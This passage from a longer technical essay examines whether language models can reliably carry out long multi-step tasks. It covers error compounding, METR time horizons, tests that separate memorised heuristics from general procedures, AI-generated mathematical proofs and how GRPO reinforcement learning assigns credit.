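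The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which cannot happen if the error rate is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with a long history of correct answers, but wrong answers still reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters. A possible reason is that the most probable continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so in this respect it underestimates how quickly language models' errors add up.

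The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which learned through RL to write a chain of thought, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. That supports premise 3, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of RL. The thinking versions do not receive their earlier chains of thought as input, so each turn is closer to a fresh start. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers deleted the history.

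In another test, the researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, handled no more than six. Its thinking version, R1, passed 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, 80% success over 2,176 steps means about one error in 10,000 steps.

Reasoning models still have trouble with length itself. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that started with the same 24 steps, and the model tried each version eight times. In the first experiment, it got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573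 of 800 runs of the long one.

So the same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on average. Doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps cut its success rate on the first 48 steps by more than 31 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for only about half of that drop. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

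### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a fresh start at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, but their success rate dropped sharply to zero with more disks. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

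Their system, MAKER, generates one move at a time using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the prompt until one answer leads every other by three votes. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often occur when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

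The mathematics of voting explains how a small model could do this. If votes are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e) / e)^k)

where k is the lead required to win. With an error rate of about one in 1,000, a single attempt at each move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. A lead of three cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is only about 0.1%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which means that much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

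Errors were close to independent here. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 sample moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. A few moves in the full puzzle were harder to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at some step, voting makes an error there more likely.

What the models vote on also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on complete answers to their adding task barely helped. Meyerson and colleagues explain that this kind of vote fails because two long sequences of moves seldom match from beginning to end. By their formula, having a model with a 1% error rate produce 1,000 moves per vote would make each move in the puzzle about 23,000 times as expensive.

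MAKER is strong evidence that a system can carry out a very long task without any new RL. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps that each had a single correct answer, to test execution separately from insight. A programmer tracking down a fault has to work out the steps, and two good next steps may look nothing alike. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper that discusses MAKER as an example of cross-checking, excludes general debate between language models from its main theory because the messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". The case for RL is therefore stronger for choosing steps and recognising errors in messy work than for following a known procedure.

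### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability on work closer to a real job. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it measures the length of each task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

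To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve of the model's success against the logarithm of human time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals start without the background knowledge of someone already in the job, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

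METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits the arithmetic of the checker. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. (Without a chain of thought, horizons are much shorter, probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on the different set of tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.)

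The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, even if only a few people tried it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November 2026, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting the people who failed raised horizons by 28–47%.

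ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and this bias might change the trend as well.

Long horizons are especially uncertain because METR has had few long tasks and has often estimated how long people would need for them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before it introduced the new tasks in November, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

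Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes people, equal ratios between time horizons need not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

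### The gap between 50% and 80%

Most jobs require succeeding more than half the time, so the horizon at a higher success rate is more relevant to premise 1. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to calculate it, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The compounding formula then applies with minutes instead of steps, and each agent's half-life is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

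On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An AI model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than 25 minutes.

METR's figures show a wider gap than this. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) relays those for GPT-5 in another LessWrong post, *tdko's Shortform*. The last row has METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from before the March correction.

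| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |

These three models do not establish a trend, partly because METR enlarged its set of tasks before it tested Opus 4.6. But Zhao's analysis of the larger set found a similar result. In the fitted curves for nine of the ten leading models, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

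Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This would explain why they do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than his first model predicts. Human results had already shown a similar pattern. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would put their success at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%, possibly because they were correcting their earlier mistakes.

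Zhao shows that the curves cannot support Ord's new conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape (a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote). Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, roughly a fifth as long, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

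METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that such differences between tasks are a large part of the explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For some leading models, the rates seemed to rise, but only if steps are assumed to be equally hard in short and long tasks. Zhao's own experiment with arithmetic contradicted that assumption.

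GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which matters for the argument about RL. Retries and voting can fix occasional slips, but they do little for a task the model never completes, unless someone can divide it into steps the model can do. Part of the gap between 50% and 80% is therefore a lack of ability, and closing that part takes a better model or a better method, not just more careful execution.

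At the current pace, models may not take long to go from 50% to 80% success on a given task. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. If both now double every 3.6 months, that improvement would take about seven months when the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, or about 14 months when it is 7% as long.

Agents' horizons may be even shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses estimates derived from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not METR's measurements, so some of the difference may come from the extrapolation. But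 METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its tasks have clear instructions and a program to score the result, which most jobs lack.

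## Heuristics and memorised patterns in language models

Long tasks expose a model's errors but not their causes. According to premise 2, models that learn only by predicting text make these errors because they rely too heavily on heuristics and memorised patterns. A correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it, so researchers change the problem and check whether the model still answers correctly, or examine the calculations inside the model.

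### Recall, heuristics and procedures

A model that correctly answers 47 × 36 may have recalled the product, worked it out with heuristics, or followed a general procedure such as long multiplication. Long multiplication works for numbers of any length because it applies the same few rules to each pair of digits.

Heuristics are more powerful in combination than individually. The answer to 36 × 47 ends in 2, lies roughly between 1,650 and 1,750, and is divisible by 9 because 36 is. Only 1,692 meets all three conditions, so a model could get this product right every time without multiplying. The same approach would fail on larger numbers. For two ten-digit numbers, rules of this kind still give the first and last digits of the product but leave most of the digits in between undetermined.

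Recall, heuristics and procedures break down under different changes, which is what makes it possible to tell them apart.

| Test | Recall | Heuristics | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | Fails | Mostly work | Works |
| New rules, such as counting in base 9 | Fails | Fail | Works after a small adjustment |
| More steps | Fails | Get worse quickly | Works, apart from occasional slips |
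| Looking inside the model | A stored answer | Many partial rules | Intermediate results |

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. All versions of a problem require the same steps, so a model that works out its answers should do about equally well on each.

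Many of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, solved 88% of the original problems but an average of 82% of the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One possible reason for the drop is that the original problems had leaked into the training data. Stronger models lost less. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%.

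Desi Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that the 100 original problems are a small sample, and that even the larger drops are not statistically significant once the calculation allows for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows if one accepts Ivanova's assumptions.

Their other experiment had much larger effects. They added a remark to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With these remarks, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 81% to 18%, GPT-4o's from 95% to 63% and o1-preview's from 93% to 77%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark often made little difference.

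Subtracting the small kiwis seems to come from the heuristic that every number in a school problem is there to be used. Children also learn this heuristic. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 pupils, 76 combined the numbers to give an age.

Some of the added remarks are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. So part of the drop may come from models misinterpreting the questions. Still, o1-preview, which had learned to reason through RL, lost less than half as many points as GPT-4o.

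### New rules

A model can handle new numbers by using heuristics that fit ordinary base-10 arithmetic. To rule this out, researchers can test it in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 7 × 6 is 46 (four nines and a six), so 47 × 36 ends in 6, and the full answer is 1,846. Anyone who understands long multiplication can adapt it to base 9, but a memorised base-10 product or last-digit rule gives the wrong answer.

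In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on familiar and altered versions of addition and ten other tasks. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly every time in base 10 but only 23% of the time in base 9. With a chain of thought, its accuracy was 98% in base 10 and 39% in base 9. It seemed to understand the instruction to use base 9, since it gave the next number in that base correctly in 90% of cases. Familiarity with a base seems to have mattered more than its closeness to base 10, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

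Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73% of short Python programs, but only 25% when the prompt said that list positions are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

These scores are low but well above zero, and GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 addition rose to 88% when it was given sixteen worked examples. It apparently had most of what the procedure requires but did not use it by default. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together. They also suspect that people would do worse in base 9 when rushed but would manage with enough time.

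Base 9 appears in textbooks, so a model may have been trained on it. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests models on rules that were kept out of their training data. A row of 20 cells, each on or off, changes at every step. A hidden rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of the two cells on each side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules. The model is given ten steps and has to infer the rule and apply it to predict a later state.

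A four-layer transformer predicted the next state with 95% accuracy. It could not have recalled the rules, so it had learned a general way to infer them. But its accuracy fell to 40% when it had to apply the rule twice before answering, and to below 25% when it had to apply it three times. A model trained with RL to write intermediate text could handle three applications, and one trained on step-by-step solutions exceeded 90% accuracy even with four.

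The researchers also gave large language models a version of the task in words, about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands. With seven friends and a simple rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted one round ahead 72% of the time and four rounds ahead 69% of the time. A model following a procedure would show this kind of slow decline. The scores are probably too low, because the software that read the answers got only about 80% of them right. With 20 friends and a more complicated rule, no model got above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the best models may now be able to solve the harder version.

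Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles also has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The finished o3 scored about 3% on it, but less than a year later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%.

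Recall does not easily explain these results, because the foundation keeps the test puzzles private. They fit Chollet's account of skill better, since a company can generate any number of similar puzzles and train on them. o3's low score on the second version suggests that some of its success was specific to the first. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best models at the time scored below 1%. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, and the history of the first two versions is a reason not to read much into a low score at launch.

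### More steps

Adding digits makes multiplication harder without changing the method. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. GPT-3 became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working.

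Falling accuracy alone does not show that a model lacks the procedure, since small errors add up over many steps, but Dziri and colleagues have more specific evidence. When an answer was wrong, its first and last digits were often right, as they would be if the model had used the heuristics described above. Correct answers also tended to involve partial calculations that were common in the training data. When a model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, 82% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. Those answers can't have depended entirely on the steps the model wrote down.

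Later models do much better. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found that OpenAI's o1 multiplied nine-digit numbers with decent accuracy and that o3-mini began to struggle only beyond 13 digits. Long multiplication of two 13-digit numbers takes 169 single-digit products. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. They trained it on full solutions, then removed the steps a few at a time. GPT-2 Small is about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, so GPT-3's failure must have had more to do with its training than with any limit of transformers at that size.

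The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles of adjustable length, including the Towers of Hanoi. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, these models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

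Familiarity also seemed to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves and is probably much rarer in training text.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper that names Claude Opus as a co-author. It argues that the models reached their output length limits, and that some of their outputs gave this as the reason for stopping. It also notes that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so models scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Models could solve the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for a program that would print the moves. Lawsen later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

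The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain the failure with three pairs. The point about output length is weaker. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,500 tokens and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 10,000, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000 available. A model might still have stopped short of writing out a long, repetitive list, which would fit the shorter chains of thought. The program appears in many textbooks, so a model can recall it.

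Neither paper settles whether the models had a general procedure. The Towers of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a known method over a very large number of moves, and MAKER did this by taking one move at a time. Failure on the river puzzle is better evidence for premise 2, because the puzzle is short enough that length can't explain the failure.

### Inside the model

All of these tests infer a model's method from its answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked for the method directly inside four models, including Llama 3 8B. The models had only been pretrained, and the researchers used problems with single-token answers, such as 226 − 68.

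To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on this problem while replacing one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component was important if this moved the model's output towards the other problem's answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each rule makes 158 only slightly more likely, but together they make it the most likely answer, much as three conditions were enough to single out 1,692. Rules of this kind accounted for 91% of the important neurons. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a problem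 reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of others. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

This is the most direct support for premise 2, because these models had only learned to predict text. However, they had to answer immediately. People who have to multiply without a scratch pad also estimate, so the study shows how a model guesses when it can't write out steps, not how it calculates in a chain of thought. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models treat a number like 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, and that a model that reads single digits might use another method.

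If heuristics come from pretraining, RL might replace them with something better. Nagar and Tan tested this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026), using three small models and tic-tac-toe. Before RL, the models found the best move in at most 8% of positions, even when software forced them to answer in the right format. After RL, they found it in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and the training.

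The models did about as well on positions unlike any in their training data, even after allowing for rotations and reflections, so they were not just recalling moves. But they didn't seem to have learned that a rotated board is the same position, because they chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board only a little over half the time. The best model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words.

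The models' internal activity suggests why. Even before RL, Nagar and Tan could read from it perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers. Strategic facts, such as whether a player had to block, were harder to read before RL, and training did not make them easier to read. RL had apparently taught the models to make better use of information already in the prompt.

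This result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned to reason just because it improves through RL. But the models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers do not claim that the result holds for the largest models. They also recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its chain of thought, so they would have missed any threat the model worked out while writing.

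Other researchers have found procedures inside models. *Opening the Black Box* describes a small transformer that learned to find paths through branching diagrams. It used a standard algorithm, working backwards from the goal one level per layer. The survey also reports evidence of shortcuts in larger models. On questions that combine two facts, for example, a model can often jump straight from the first name to the answer without identifying the link between them. When researchers removed the questions that allowed this shortcut, scores fell to nearly a third.

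### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against premise 2's picture of language models comes from mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page paper, posted by Anthropic on December 2, 2026, in which an internal Claude model settled that problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model constructed one that does not. Two days later, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

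A model can't recall a whole proof that nobody has written. Heuristics that work only in common cases aren't enough either, because the proof-checking software that verified these results rejects a proof with a single invalid step. People can follow the results, not just computers. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

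Proofs like these could still depend heavily on heuristics. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's guesses about the next step is right. If a program rejects the other 999, the whole system can still produce a flawless proof. The search and the checker make the result reliable, while the model's guesses make the search short enough to finish. The system found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof on the third day of a run, which is long enough for many failed attempts. Failed runs also get less attention than successful ones, so the published proofs don't show how often the same models fail.

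Nobody outside the companies can check how much the models were trained on related problems, since the training methods are mostly unpublished. A new proof may use only known techniques. For example, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches recently raised the record for the "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

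But human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture with Ricci flow, a technique Richard Hamilton had introduced about twenty years earlier, and nobody concludes that Perelman was reciting. Combining known techniques in a new proof requires seeing which ones fit and adapting them until every step holds. A definition of pattern matching that includes this work would also include much of what people call reasoning.

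The proofs do not show how far this ability extends. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) observed in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that companies mostly demonstrated reasoning models on mathematics and code, where they can generate huge amounts of verified data. He doubted that the method would work well in the open-ended world. The proofs cannot settle this doubt, because they come from mathematics, where he expected the method to succeed.

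The proofs also do not refute premise 2 as stated, which is about models that learn only by predicting text. The companies have not published how they trained the models that produced the proofs, but RL is now a standard part of training for mathematics. The proofs are therefore evidence about what language models can become, but provide little evidence about what pretraining alone can produce.

### A ceiling, a stage or a part of reasoning

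The proofs are strong evidence that at least some language models can do more than apply heuristics, and so are more modest results, such as a small transformer that infers rules it has never seen.

Some evidence suggests that heuristics and memorised patterns are a stage in training. *Opening the Black Box* describes experiments in which small transformers first memorised their training examples and switched to a general method only after a long period without visible progress. Researchers call this grokking. The switch happened sooner when more of the examples required the model to combine facts, which made memorising them less efficient.

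But models don't always reach the next stage. Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 training GPT-3 to multiply, continuing long after it had mastered its practice problems, and it never learned to handle larger numbers. Nikankin and colleagues followed one of their models through pretraining and saw its arithmetic heuristics build up gradually, with no sign of an algorithm replacing them. Text prediction rewards whatever gets the next token right, and a bag of heuristics is good enough for short sums.

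Heuristics are also a lasting part of reasoning in both people and machines. Chess masters can remember a position from a real game far better than beginners can after a glance, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, so much of their skill lies in stored patterns. Even long multiplication relies on recall, although the procedure determines which facts to recall and what to do with them. A person working out 47 × 36 on paper remembers that 7 × 6 is 42, and may notice a mistake because the answer should be a little under 1,800.

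So the useful question for premise 2 is whether a model can fall back on a procedure when its heuristics fail. In these tests, models without RL for reasoning often could not, even with a chain of thought. GPT-4, for example, scored 39% in base 9. Reasoning models usually did better, which fits the case for RL. But they were also newer and often trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that RL caused the improvement.

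## How reinforcement learning trains multi-step reasoning

How RL works, and an experiment that scored the same model before and after RL, are better evidence for premise 3 (that RL supplies what text prediction leaves out) than comparisons between different models.

### One training step

Suppose a model early in training makes eight attempts at 47 × 36. The attempts differ because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two attempts reach the correct answer, 1,692, and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0.

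The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the rewards' spread around it, is 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for each correct attempt and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to the attempt's advantage.

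The same calculation for other groups of eight shows that rare results count most.

| Correct attempts | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A group that is all right or all wrong teaches nothing. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

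The problems therefore have to get harder as the model improves. If the model solves a problem half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong ones. If it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time, fewer than 8% of groups do. Even an ideal problem becomes nearly useless once the model has learned to solve it. A program that generates multiplication problems can add digits, but a fixed collection of exam questions eventually runs out of useful problems.

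### The objective

This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), "policy" being the RL term for the probabilities with which a model acts. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Training adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD ) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is the quantity to increase.
- E means the average over the training problems and the sampled attempts.
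- G is the number of attempts in a group, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for attempts i = 1 to G.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, calculated as above.
- ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1.
- The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a number the developers choose. "Min" takes the smaller of the two products.
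- D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. It is zero if both give an attempt the same probability. β sets how much this distance counts.

For a correct attempt, the objective grows with ρᵢ, so training makes the attempt more likely. With ε = 0.2, the gain stops once the attempt is 20% more likely than before, which keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much. For a wrong attempt, the gain stops once the attempt is 20% less likely. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each token separately and averages over the length of the attempt.

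Developers have since loosened these restraints. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek's later R1-Zero model used 0.001. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the D term to encourage exploration, and raises the upper limit of the clip so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. At ε = 0.2, the objective gives no further reward for raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2%. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) mentions another variant that does not divide by the attempt's length or the standard deviation.

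### Which step deserves the credit

GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage. If a correct chain of thought is 10,000 tokens long, every token gets the same advantage, for example +1.73, including tokens in a detour that contributed nothing. Finding out which steps led to the result is called the credit-assignment problem. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is.

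Comparing many attempts solves part of the problem. Suppose two attempts at 47 × 36 both start with 47 × 30 = 1,410. One reaches the correct answer, while the other writes 47 × 6 = 272 and ends with 1,682. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the effects on the shared first step roughly cancel out, and training mostly changes the later steps, where the attempts differ. When chains are long, averaging out the irrelevant differences between them can take a great many attempts.

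*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual steps. A second model scores every step, and the software normalises the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If this model accepts all three steps of the correct attempt but only the first step of the wrong one, the advantages are as follows.

| Step | Result reward, correct attempt | Result reward, wrong attempt | Step rewards, correct attempt | Step rewards, wrong attempt |
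|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 | +1 | −1 | +2.12 | −2.12 |
| 47 × 6 | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | −2.83 |
| Adding up | +1 | −1 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

The shared first step still cancels out, but the largest penalty now falls on the mistake. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step rewards worked better than result rewards on both mathematics benchmarks. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on word problems. In that comparison, training on results alone needed fewer labels but often led to "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps substantially reduced errors in the intermediate steps.

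GRPO derives from an older method, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. In principle, these predictions show which tokens improved the model's chances. But the second network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the final reward is hard to predict early in a long chain of reasoning because later steps may revise earlier ones. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute and is easier to run.

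### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

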